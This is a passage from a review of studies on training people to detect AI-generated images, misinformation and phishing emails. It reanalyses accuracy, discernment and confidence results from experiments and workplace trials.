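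Geissler and colleagues' data don't settle whether their lessons made people more sceptical of real images, although they conclude that the lessons did not. For the hints with pictures, the interval runs from a gain of about 1 point on real images to a loss of about 9, and they describe the test itself as inconclusive. That result was almost unavoidable with only five real images per person.

The group that had practised with feedback was the most confident and the worst at catching fakes, though none of the differences in confidence was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the difference in confidence is real, the practice made people surer without making them better at catching fakes. The practice fakes included some obvious ones, such as the well-known image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, so people may have expected the test to be easier than it was.

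Two weeks later, 764 people took a second test with new images. No group still did significantly better than the control group, and the picture group's lead had shrunk from 13 points to 5.

Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, got better results from feedback, but on an easier test. They showed 110 people 40 videos from each of two collections, told them the right answer after every judgment, and then had them judge the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other. These gains were strikingly small, given that participants had already heard every answer. Some of the improvement may have come from remembering particular videos, and the study didn't use new videos to test whether people had learned anything more general. Participants rated their confidence only once, at the end, when it exceeded their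 accuracy by 12 to 13 points. Without an earlier rating, it is unclear whether feedback had raised or lowered their overconfidence.

In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (2025), Chen, Seo and colleagues found that three kinds of training made people both better at detecting synthetic faces and more confident in their decisions. The 237 participants took two rounds of lessons, with a test of 32 faces before, between and after them. One group studied artefacts, the visible flaws that generators leave. Another looked at sets of real faces, each followed by a synthetic face that combined some of their features. A third group did both.

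Kamali and colleagues summarise the result as a gain of nearly 20 points on synthetic faces and a loss of 5 points on real ones. Half the test faces were real, so overall accuracy would have risen by about 7 points. Compared with lessons that included real faces, the second round of artefact lessons tended to make people worse at recognising real faces. Chen and colleagues suggest that seeing faces known to be real keeps people from calling everything fake. There was no untrained group, so some of the extra confidence may have come from taking the test three times.

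### A half-hour lesson for intelligence analysts

Kamali and colleagues' half-hour lesson for 32 United States intelligence analysts also included real images. An expert went through 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. The real ones had flaws too, such as damage from file compression, to teach the analysts that a flaw doesn't prove an image is fake. Before the lesson, the analysts were about as accurate as members of the public had been on the larger pool the test images came from.

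Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%. They also report that sensitivity (d′) rose significantly, by 0.36, while response bias (c) changed by a small, non-significant −0.12. They attribute most of the gain to real images, on which accuracy rose by 14 points, compared with 4 points on AI-generated images.

The rise in d′ is good evidence of learning, but the 9 points are not the average effect of the training. The two groups of analysts judged the two sets of images in opposite orders, and Kamali and colleagues' regression estimates imply the following accuracy for each group.

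| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 72% (set A) | 73% (set B) | +1 |
| Second group | 68% (set B) | 78% (set A) | +10 |

The reported 9 points are the difference between the two changes. Any benefit that both groups got from the training cancels out, and what remains mostly reflects set B being harder. Estimating the effect of training requires comparing trained and untrained analysts on the same images. On set A, trained analysts scored 78% and untrained analysts 72%. On set B, they scored 73% and 68%. The average gain is therefore between 5 and 6 points.

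The same calculation gives a gain of about 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 on real ones, which reverses the reported pattern. These figures also fit the signal detection results better, because gains of 4 points on AI-generated images and 14 on real ones would have moved c in the opposite direction.

Even after this correction, the analysts caught more fakes without wrongly flagging more real images, a better result than most of the other lessons achieved. Kamali and colleagues don't report the confidence ratings, so it is unclear whether the analysts also became more confident. The researchers also didn't test the analysts again later.

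### General and model-specific lessons

Different generators leave different flaws, so a lesson that covers all of them may teach cues that don't apply to the image being judged. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this on 524 people, using faces from five generators. StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD are generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real photographs. The other two were Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5), which makes images from written descriptions, and the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-5.

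Guo and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one generator and one type of lesson. The general lesson was a five-minute video about flaws from all five generators, followed by ten practice questions. The model-specific lesson was a video of one to three minutes about the assigned generator, followed by five questions. Before and after the lesson, people judged ten single images as real or fake and picked the real face in each of ten real-fake pairs. The table shows accuracy before and after each lesson.

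| | General, single images | Specific, single images | General, pairs | Specific, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% | 62% → 74% | 62% → 75% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% | 68% → 82% | 67% → 89% |
| GRAM-HD | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% | 79% → 87% | 78% → 94% |
| SD3.5 | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% | 93% → 93% | 97% → 99% |
| GPT-5 | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% | 81% → 85% | 89% → 96% |

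Participants found images from the newer generators easier to spot, even before training. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the polished, idealised look of many SD3.5 and GPT-5 images, which people notice without being told. The flaws in StyleGAN3 faces are subtler and include small diamond-shaped patterns in the skin that become clear only under magnification.

On single images, the model-specific lessons had their clearest advantage over the general lesson with SD3.5 and GPT-5. The specific lessons raised accuracy by 8 points on SD3.5 and 12 points on GPT-5, while the general lesson lowered it by 6.8 points on SD3.5 and barely changed it on GPT-5. After the general lesson, people mistook significantly more real faces for fakes if their test included fakes from SD3.5, GPT-5 or StyleGAN3. Guo and colleagues found no significant increase in this error after the specific lessons.

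The pairs help to explain the drop in accuracy on SD3.5. Becoming more suspicious of every face doesn't help someone choose between two when one of them must be real, so accuracy on pairs is a fairly pure measure of discernment. For SD3.5 it stayed at 93% after the general lesson while accuracy on single images fell, so people had probably lowered their criterion for calling a face fake without losing any ability to tell the faces apart. With the GANs, accuracy on pairs rose after both kinds of lesson, which a change of criterion can't explain.

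Model-specific lessons are limited in practice because someone looking at a suspicious profile picture seldom knows which generator might have made it. In the experiments, people who took these lessons always judged images from the generator they had just studied.

Confidence followed performance fairly well. People rated it once after each test, on a five-point scale. The rise from 3.41 to 3.78 in the model-specific group was significant, but the rise from 3.49 to 3.57 in the general group was not. Guo and colleagues don't break these ratings down by generator, so we can't tell whether the people who got worse on SD3.5 felt surer.

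After the second test, 89.9% of participants across both groups agreed that the training had helped them identify deepfakes. Even if everyone in the model-specific group agreed, at least about 80% of the general group must have agreed too, although that group's confidence had hardly changed. Most of these participants may have been right, since the general lesson helped with deepfakes from several generators.

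Five months later, 342 of the participants repeated the second test without another lesson. Accuracy did not fall significantly for any of the 20 combinations of generator, lesson and format, but each combination had only about 34 people, so sizeable losses could have gone undetected. The largest measured drop was 7.3 points, on StyleGAN2 pairs after the general lesson. Participants also saw the same images as before, along with 20 new ones. Results on the new images were similar, but Guo and colleagues treat that comparison as descriptive. These differences may partly explain why the gains seemed to last longer than in Geissler and colleagues' experiment, where the later test used only new images.

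Confidence in the model-specific group fell significantly over the five months, from 3.67 to 3.41 among those who returned, which matches the whole group's average before the lesson. These people seem to have kept most of the skill and lost the extra confidence. Accuracy and confidence diverged more sharply in an earlier experiment by Diel, Bäuerle and Teufel, which Guo and colleagues cite. Training raised accuracy from 44.2% to 64.7% but lowered people's self-efficacy, perhaps because it showed them how convincing a fake can be.

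### Rare fakes, divided attention and new generators

Fakes made up half the images in most of these tests and two-thirds of those used by Geissler and colleagues. They may be much rarer in ordinary life. If 10 profile pictures in 1,000 were fake, people would catch 5 of them and wrongly flag 313 real faces at the rates in Bray and colleagues' control group. With advice and reminders, they would catch 7 and wrongly flag 391. At the rates implied by Kamali and colleagues' estimates, training would help people catch about one more fake and wrongly flag about 30 fewer real faces, but they would still wrongly flag more than 300. People who knew that fakes were rare would presumably flag fewer images, but they might also stop looking carefully. None of these experiments varied the proportion of fakes to test this.

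The participants also had unusually good conditions. They knew that some images were fake, and judging them was their only task. Bray and colleagues' participants spent an average of 78 seconds on each face and saw it at 720 by 720 pixels. Instagram limited profile pictures to 110 by 110 pixels, where a mismatched earring is almost invisible. But Somoray and Miller point out that in real life people can also consider who posted a video and whether its content is plausible.

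Detection accuracy also depends on the footage. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, tested untrained people on a standard collection of videos and on phone recordings of everyday activities at home. Their average accuracy was 74% on the standard videos and 78% on the home recordings, so rougher footage did not make the task harder for people. Automated detectors were less accurate on the home recordings, at 54% compared with 61% on the standard videos. A lesson tested on well-lit, front-facing videos might therefore work better or worse on ordinary ones, and finding out requires testing it on ordinary videos.

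New generators are the hardest problem for any lesson based on visible flaws. Some experiments tested people on images from generators other than those in the lesson. Chen and colleagues taught with StyleGAN3 faces and included StyleGAN2 faces in the test, and Geissler and colleagues taught mostly with DALL-E 3 images and tested partly with Midjourney images. But all these generators already existed when the researchers wrote the lessons. A laboratory test can't show how well people will spot fakes from a generator released a year later, when some of the flaws they learned to look for no longer appear in fakes but they may still think they see them in real photographs.

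## Misinformation games and lessons, reanalysed for discernment

Lessons on misinformation usually teach people to recognise manipulation, because a false news story has no visual flaws like the merged fingers or odd earrings in a fake image. The most prominent of these lessons are games based on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. In theory, people who see a weakened example of a misleading message, along with an explanation of the trick behind it, should better resist the full-strength version later.

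Bad News is the best known of these games and has been played more than a million times. The Cambridge psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden developed it with DROG, a Dutch media platform. Players act as producers of fake news and choose what to post in a simulated Twitter feed. They have to gain followers without letting a credibility meter fall to zero, and they earn a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The game takes about 15 minutes. Its designers hope that teaching techniques, rather than particular false claims, will protect people against stories they have never seen.

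### The first randomised test

Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, randomly assigned 96 people to play Bad News and 102 to play Tetris. Before and after playing, everyone rated the reliability of 18 false posts, three for each technique, and their confidence in each judgment, both on seven-point scales. The researchers had made up the posts, so nobody could have already seen them debunked.

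The average reliability rating fell by 0.45 points among Bad News players and by 0.09 among Tetris players, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Confidence rose by 0.22 points among Bad News players and fell by 0.06 among Tetris players, a difference of 0.52 standard deviations. Basol and colleagues concluded that the game had made people better at spotting misinformation and more confident in their judgments.

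Either better discernment or greater suspicion of everything would lower ratings for false posts. Participants also rated three true posts, which could have helped separate these explanations, but Basol and colleagues left them out of their paper. They did acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the game helped people recognise real news.

### The reanalysis

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the raw data from this experiment and four other published studies. Four of the five tested Bad News, and the fifth tested Go Viral!, a five-minute COVID-19 misinformation game supported by the UK Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization. The reanalysis used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which treat every point on a rating scale as a possible cut-off.

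Suppose readers rate the reliability of 100 false posts and 100 true ones from 1 to 7. We can then count how many posts of each kind they would flag at each cut-off.

| Flag posts rated | 1 | 2 or less | 3 or less | 4 or less | 5 or less | 6 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False posts flagged | 20% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 88% | 96% |
| True posts flagged | 5% | 14% | 28% | 45% | 66% | 88% |

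Each column gives one point on a graph, with the percentage of true posts flagged on the horizontal axis and the percentage of false posts flagged on the vertical. If we join the points with straight lines, from 0% on both axes to 100% on both, the area under the resulting curve is 0.71. So if we pick one false post and one true post at random, the true one has the higher rating about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

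Suppose a game makes readers rate every post one point lower, except those already at 1. The average rating falls from 3.2 to 2.4 for false posts and from 4.5 to 3.6 for true posts. The ratings of false posts alone would suggest that the game worked, but the area under the curve is still about 0.70. The points have moved along the same curve because readers flag more posts without telling true from false any better.

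To measure readiness to flag, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used an index called B″D. In terms of the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F, it is:

B″D = [HF − (1 − H)(1 − F)] ÷ [HF + (1 − H)(1 − F)]

The index runs from −1 for someone who flags nothing to +1 for someone who flags everything, so it rises as people flag more, whereas c falls. They calculated it at each of the six cut-offs and averaged the results. Unlike d′, neither the index nor the area depends on the assumption that impressions follow bell curves of equal spread.

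The table shows their results for people who played one of the games. Where a study had several later tests, the "after" figures are averages.

| Test | People | Area before | Area after | B″D before | B″D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, first in-game survey | 13,564 | .88 | .91 | −.09 | .04 |
| Bad News, Basol and colleagues | 96 | .73 | .75 | .07 | .24 |
| Bad News, first set of posts | 480 | .75 | .78 | .21 | .36 |
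| Bad News, second set of posts | 480 | .83 | .84 | .14 | .17 |
| Bad News, 13-week study | 58 | .88 | .88 | −.16 | .14 |
| Bad News, 9-week study | 54 | .74 | .77 | .05 | .20 |
| Go Viral!, in-game survey | 1,771 | .89 | .90 | .03 | .13 |
| Go Viral!, randomised test | 151 | .86 | .89 | .05 | .21 |

Readiness to flag posts rose significantly in seven of the eight tests. Discernment, measured by the area under the ROC curve, rose significantly in only three. In the randomised Go Viral! test, the gain in discernment appeared a week later, on easier posts, and the control group, who played Tetris, improved on those posts too. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham pooled the results and found that the games raised readiness to flag by 0.41 standard deviations compared with control groups. Discernment rose by 0.08 standard deviations, which was not significant.

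The title of their paper says that the games "do not improve discrimination", which is a little stronger than this evidence supports. Their test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 around the 0.08, so the pooled data are also consistent with a worthwhile gain. The interval is wide partly because Tetris players improved on the easier posts. The evidence better supports the conclusion that the original studies had not shown a gain in discernment, although most of them had claimed one.

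Some of those claims rested on comparing how much belief fell in false posts and in true ones, but even that comparison can mislead. If readers first flag 26% of false posts and 5% of true ones, and later flag 50% and 16%, their belief in false posts falls by 24 points and in true ones by only 11, yet d′ is 1.0 both times. When people start out believing nearly all true posts, a general rise in suspicion will usually reduce belief in false posts more than in true ones.

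Reanalysing the published ratings can show whether they support the published conclusion, but it can't make up for an experiment that used too few posts. Basol and colleagues' experiment included only three true posts, so each one accounts for a third of a participant's area under the ROC curve, and one unusual headline can distort the result.

Four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada therefore repeated the experiment with 24 false posts and eight true ones. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, report that players' belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and their belief in true posts by 0.51. The 353 participants showed no gain in discernment, as measured by the area under the curve, and the data were about eight times more likely if the players and the Tetris group did not differ than if they did. The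 teams did not ask about confidence.

The average ratings alone would have been weaker evidence. Graham and colleagues calculate that they had only about an even chance of detecting a game that lowered belief in false posts by 0.57 points without changing belief in true posts. One of the four teams found that belief fell significantly more for false posts than for true ones. But belief in true posts fell in all four replications, so the game almost certainly made these students more suspicious of true posts too.

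### What the extra confidence could mean

Basol and colleagues counted the rise in confidence as a benefit. In inoculation theory, people who are certain of their attitudes are better at resisting attempts to change them. But the rise is less welcome if the game changed only people's readiness to flag items and not their discernment.

The researchers point out that confidence rose significantly only among people who had lowered their ratings of the false posts, and describe this as updating in the right direction. But someone who has become suspicious of everything also lowers those ratings. The comparison is also statistically weak. The game's effect on confidence was 0.31 points among people who had lowered their ratings and 0.14 among the rest, and the published intervals are wide enough that chance could explain the difference.

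In the earlier model of impressions, confidence in judging false posts can rise without any learning. For example, a game might add 0.5 to the impression that every post makes without changing the cut-offs for flagging a post or for feeling sure.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False posts flagged | 60% | 77% |
| True posts flagged | 40% | 60% |
| Sure answers on false posts | 33% | 44% |
| Sure answers on true posts | 33% | 33% |
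| True posts flagged with certainty | 11% | 23% |

d′ is 0.5 throughout. A researcher who measured confidence only on false posts would see it rise along with the number of correct answers, and could easily conclude that people had learned something and knew it. On true posts, people are sure as often as before, but more of their sure answers are wrong.

Basol and colleagues' published analysis of confidence covers only the 18 false posts, so it can't rule out that extra suspicion made people surer about false posts but less sure about true ones. Participants initially rated false posts at 3.2 on average and true posts at 4.6, on either side of the neutral point of 4, so extra suspicion would move ratings of false posts away from neutral and ratings of true posts towards it. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe confidence ratings in only two of the five studies they reanalysed, this one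 and the Go Viral! study. They didn't reanalyse the confidence ratings because their question was about discernment.

The rise in confidence may be a clue to what changed in people's minds. Someone who flags more posts just to be safe will flag some that seem only slightly suspicious, and shouldn't feel very sure about them. Greater confidence fits better with the posts themselves coming to look more suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suggest this could happen even if the game teaches its techniques well, because reputable newspapers also use emotional headlines and publish polarised coverage. A player might correctly recognise a technique but wrongly conclude that the story is false.

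### The dispute over true posts

The result of such a test depends on which true posts it includes. The first in-game survey found a small gain in discernment. Its two true posts said that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019, while one of its false posts claimed that a salary dispute would delay the eighth season of *Game of Thrones*. Players rated the true posts at 6.1 out of 7 before the game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that no game could have shaken people's belief in those posts, so the survey couldn't detect general suspicion. Basol and colleagues used more obscure true posts, including one about low television ratings for the Super Bowl. People gave true posts the top rating about 60% of the time in the first survey but only about 10% of the time in theirs.

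On this account, suspicion should grow mainly for posts that people are unsure about. But Graham and colleagues found that posts students had initially rated as true, including those that really were true, lost more credibility than ambiguous ones. They caution that high ratings also had more room to fall, and that their true posts may have used more of the techniques the game warns about than ordinary true posts do.

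Most of these tests also contained far more false posts than true ones, which complicates the results because people who notice the imbalance may sensibly start to flag more posts. This can't fully explain the increased suspicion, because Tetris players saw the same mixture and generally changed less. Go Viral! also increased suspicion in tests with equal numbers of true and false posts.

Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), including van der Linden and Roozenbeek, replied to the reanalysis in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. They accept that players sometimes rate true posts lower after a game but dispute that this does much harm. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had warned that less belief in true news could have "devastating consequences", such as people rejecting vaccines. Leder and colleagues call this hyperbolic. They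 argue that someone who lowers their rating of a true headline from 6.5 to 6 still considers it very reliable, and they know of no evidence that a humorous game makes people doubt established facts. They also cite British research that linked regional vaccine uptake to people's susceptibility to fake news but not to their belief in real news.

The reply is persuasive about vaccines, since nobody has shown that playing Bad News makes anyone refuse one. But it doesn't show that players get better at telling true from false, as originally claimed. Small losses of belief in true stories could also matter in total, because most people see far more true news than false. Leder and colleagues urge researchers to consider a game's entertainment value and reach as well as its effect on ratings. Both are good reasons to choose a game that works, but if a game only increases suspicion, its popularity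 makes more people suspicious.

### Adding feedback

A more useful response was to change the games. Leder and colleagues ran six experiments on short exercises in which players judge a few posts or headlines and learn whether their answers were right.

In the first two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to play Bad News with or without feedback. Everyone rated nine false posts and three true ones, played the game, rated a second set and, a week later, rated the first set again. The feedback covered only the second set, so people couldn't do well in the final test just by remembering the answers. In the first experiment, with 191 people, those who got feedback lowered their ratings of false posts by 0.56 standard deviations more than those who only played the game, and raised their ratings of true posts by 1.03 standard deviations more.

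Greater use of the ends of the scale could explain changes in opposite directions, but general suspicion can't. The first experiment gave positive feedback only for ratings of 1 or 2 on false posts and 6 or 7 on true ones. People who already leaned the right way could therefore learn to give more extreme ratings without getting better at telling true posts from false ones. The second experiment, with just over 300 people, separated some of these elements.

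| Type of feedback | False posts | True posts |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | −0.35 | +0.47 |
| Right or wrong, with the ideal extreme rating | −0.71 | +0.74 |
| Right or wrong, with the manipulation technique | −0.21 | +0.41 |

These are changes in standard deviations, relative to playing without feedback. Showing people the ideal extreme rating produced the largest changes, so some of the improvement in the first experiment may well have come from people using the scale differently. But right-or-wrong feedback, which counted any rating on the correct side of neutral as right, also helped. Naming the technique seemed to add nothing, and when feedback named it, the effect on false posts was no longer clearly different from zero.

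The other four experiments used surveys inside Bad News and Harmony Square, a similar game about disrupting a peaceful town during an election. In two of them, Leder and colleagues compared versions with and without feedback. The table shows the change in the average rating on the seven-point scale.

| | False posts | True posts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony Square, no feedback | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| Harmony Square, feedback | −0.19 | +0.77 |
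| Bad News, no feedback | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Bad News, feedback | −0.26 | +0.20 |

The games without feedback lowered belief in true posts, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham would have predicted, and adding feedback reversed that loss. Players who flagged a genuine headline got a warning against being too sceptical, which probably made them less ready to flag headlines as well as teaching them something about the headlines themselves.

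Leder and colleagues analysed these four experiments with ROC curves, which don't change when people just stretch their ratings towards the ends of the scale. With feedback, discernment rose by 0.39 standard deviations in Harmony Square and by 0.06, 0.06 and 0.19 in the three Bad News surveys. One of the two 0.06 gains was not significant. Players weren't randomly assigned to versions, because the versions ran at different times. Two of the surveys had no version without feedback.

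None of the six experiments tested feedback without a game, so feedback might have worked just as well alone. The first two also measured self-efficacy by asking people how confident they were that they could identify fake news and the strategies behind it. Self-efficacy did not differ between people who got feedback and people who didn't, so adding feedback to the game seems to have improved people's judgments without making them feel more capable. Leder and colleagues don't report confidence in individual answers. Without a group that played no game, the results also can't show whether Bad News itself had raised self-efficacy.

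Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment*, tested practice with feedback on its own and found that it did not work. Inductive learning means using examples to learn the difference between two categories, such as the work of two painters. The researchers randomly assigned 282 Americans to four groups. Two groups judged 42 headlines, half of them true, and learned after each whether they were right, one in a plain format and the other with badges, colours and a progress bar. A third group played Bad News, and the fourth had no training. Everyone then rated 36 new headlines, half of them true, all of which had circulated on social media.

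The four groups were about equally good at telling true headlines from false ones, and the evidence for no difference was very strong. Bad News didn't make people more suspicious of these headlines. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues list no measure of confidence.

The design may have hidden some learning because the practice headlines showed their source but the test headlines did not. Anyone who had learned to rely on the source couldn't use that lesson in the test. Leder and colleagues' false posts also came from a set that researchers had written to illustrate the game's techniques. People may find it easier to learn what those posts have in common than what distinguishes the varied false stories that circulate online.

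### The Indian study and later evidence

The strongest result in favour of unmodified Bad News came from India. Iyengar, Gupta and Priya tested 1,002 adults recruited through universities. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data and found that discernment had risen by 0.45 standard deviations. But there was no control group, and everyone saw the same two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after, so the second set might have been easier.

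In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the test with 150 Indian nationals and reversed the order of the headlines for about half of the participants. The area under the curve was .73 before the game and .72 after. Readiness to flag headlines did not change significantly overall. The researchers describe no measure of confidence.

This result makes the large Indian gain look less dependable but doesn't explain it. If easier headlines had caused the gain, people who saw the headlines in the original order should have improved too, but they didn't. The headlines were also older by then, and the new participants came from an online research platform. Each test still contained only two true headlines. Seabrooke and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a gain of 0.30 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller gain.

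Seabrooke and colleagues also discuss a study by Axelsson and colleagues of 516 Swedish school students, whose discernment rose significantly after they played Bad News. They dismiss the gain as only 0.06 standard deviations, but that figure is probably too low. The area rose from .87 to .91, slightly more than the rise from .88 to .91 in the first in-game survey, which was 0.17 standard deviations. A change of 0.06 would not normally be significant at the reported level in a group of this size. However, the Swedish study had no control group and used the same news items before and after the game.

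They call the gains from Leder and colleagues' feedback exercises negligible as well. That description is fair for two of the Bad News surveys but less so for the third, and they leave the larger gain in Harmony Square out of their overview.

A meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues (2023) concluded that inoculation does improve discernment. It covered other lessons as well as games, which may explain the more favourable result. Seabrooke and colleagues report that, in the studies Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had also reanalysed, Lu's team found mostly negative effects on the credibility of real news.

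## Phishing training tested on working staff

People in the experiments on deepfakes and false news knew that researchers were testing them. Phishing researchers can avoid this because many employers already run simulated phishing campaigns on their own staff. The employer sends an email that imitates an attack, such as a request to reset a password, then records who clicks the link, who goes on to enter a password and who reports the email to the IT department. Many campaigns include embedded training, in which only people who click see a page that explains the mistake and lists the signs they missed.

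### Two trials from 2025

The larger of two trials published in 2025 took place at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, covers eight monthly campaigns and 19,789 employees, whom the hospital randomly assigned to five groups. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, people who clicked got a lesson. It was either a static page or a question-and-answer exercise, and its content was either general or about the email they had just fallen for. The emails used ten lures, or cover stories. The table shows the share of recipients who clicked on six of them, with the four trained groups averaged.

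| Lure | Control | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Across all ten lures, trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, which is about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. This small benefit is unlikely to be due to chance, since the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower with training (95% interval 5% to 14%). Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

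The 1.7 points measure the effect of running the programme. Studying a lesson could have a larger effect, but employees who never clicked never saw a lesson, and those who did see one mostly ignored it. More than half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed the lesson in only 24% of sessions.

Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later lure than people in the same groups who had not finished one. This is the most encouraging result in the trial, but the comparison wasn't randomised, because employees chose whether to finish the lessons the hospital had randomly assigned them. Careful people may be more likely both to finish a lesson and to avoid the next lure.

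Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation. If careful people are the ones who finish lessons, those who finished a static page should also have done better later, and they did not. This is some evidence against the explanation, but finishing a static page took only a click on a button at the bottom, while finishing an interactive lesson meant answering every question. Fewer people finished the interactive lesson, and they may have been an unusually careful group. Ho and colleagues accept that selection remains a possible explanation.

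Comparing the randomised groups can't show whether the 19% benefit from finishing an interactive lesson is real. Averaged over the ten lures, people clicked 12.0% of the time in the interactive groups and 12.1% in the static ones. But so few employees finished an interactive lesson that a real benefit of that size would have lowered the interactive groups' click rate by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

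The hospital also required a yearly online security course. Employees who had recently taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before. This comparison isn't randomised either, although an employee's place in the yearly cycle depends largely on when they joined.

The second trial tested courses that staff took before any fake email arrived. In *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. One group watched fifteen short videos and took a quiz. Another did the same and then practised on sample emails with feedback. A control group had no training until the study ended. Over the next three months, each employee received one simulated phishing email.

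Security staff graded the emails with the Phish Scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An email rates as harder to detect if it has few visible warning signs and its story closely matches the messages that staff normally get. The grades predicted behaviour well. Staff clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones.

Training made no significant difference. Trained staff clicked on 10.5% of the emails and reported 9.7%, compared with 9.8% and 8.9% in the control group. The paper's title overstates these results, because the firm's compliance rules limited the control group to 462 people. Based on the published rates, the 95% interval for the effect on clicks runs from about 2 percentage points fewer to 3.5 more. The San Diego benefit of 1.7 points lies inside that interval, so the two trials don't conflict.

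Rozema and Davis also report that trained staff clicked more than the control group on easy and medium emails, but about 5 percentage points less on hard ones. They call this interaction non-significant, but its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. It would be strange if training helped people only with the hardest emails and made them worse at spotting the rest, and the control group is too small to justify believing it yet. The published figures imply that only about 84 people in that group received a medium email and that about two of them clicked. The firm's training vendor also supplied the test emails, so the course may have covered the signs in the hard ones.

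*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of research methods, recommends that phishing trials publish the flow diagram used in medicine, which shows how many people the researchers assigned, followed and analysed. A diagram would help here because the firm enrolled 14,051 people and 12,511 completed the study, but the degrees of freedom in the main statistical test imply that it included about 12,100. Similar shares of the trained and control groups dropped out, although only the trained groups had a course they could leave unfinished.

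### Lesson or reminder

Two earlier trials by researchers at ETH Zurich produced opposite results. In the first, described in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. A random half saw a lesson whenever they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the other half. The lesson couldn't affect anyone's first mistake, and the excess came from repeated ones: 801 people in the lesson group clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other group.

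The same trial tested a warning banner above the email. Staff clicked 3,964 times without a banner and 1,427 times with a short one, a drop of nearly two-thirds. But the company put these banners only on its simulated emails, so some staff may have learned that a banner meant a test.

The second trial lasted six weeks and used three emails. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 4,554 employees among nine combinations of lessons, threats and rewards. The threat was an email, copied to the employee's manager, saying that another mistake would mean compulsory training. Employees in the control group who failed a test never learned that they had failed. The table covers people who entered a password at least once.

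| After a first mistake | People | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Lesson the next day | 146 | 13.7% | 0% |
| Threat without a lesson | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The immediate lesson did significantly better than nothing, but most of the difference comes from the people who fell for all three emails, ten without the lesson and one with it. The threat, which taught nothing about phishing, worked at least as well as the lesson. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works by reminding people that phishing exists. Their interviews with repeat victims support this, since almost none had read the lesson, and the few who did read it said they already knew what was in it. One interviewee blamed the volume of email, saying "You just click: Next, next, next".

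A reminder may not fully explain the results. The next-day lesson and the threat had the lowest rates of repeated mistakes, and both involved the employee's supervisor, so some people may have been more careful because they felt watched. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested a reminder on its own.

If most of the benefit comes from reminders, it should fade between campaigns. That may be why the first Zurich trial, with emails about two months apart, found no benefit. But fading can't explain why the lesson group did worse than people who got no lesson.

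Most employers don't run trials and have only their click logs, which make it hard to separate the effect of a lesson from the habits of the people who trigger it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 campaigns that an American university ran between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email, and therefore saw a lesson, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. After adjusting for stable differences between employees and for their past behaviour, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the later click rate by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, less than the raw gap of 11 points. Because everyone who clicked saw a lesson, even the adjusted estimate can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the click.

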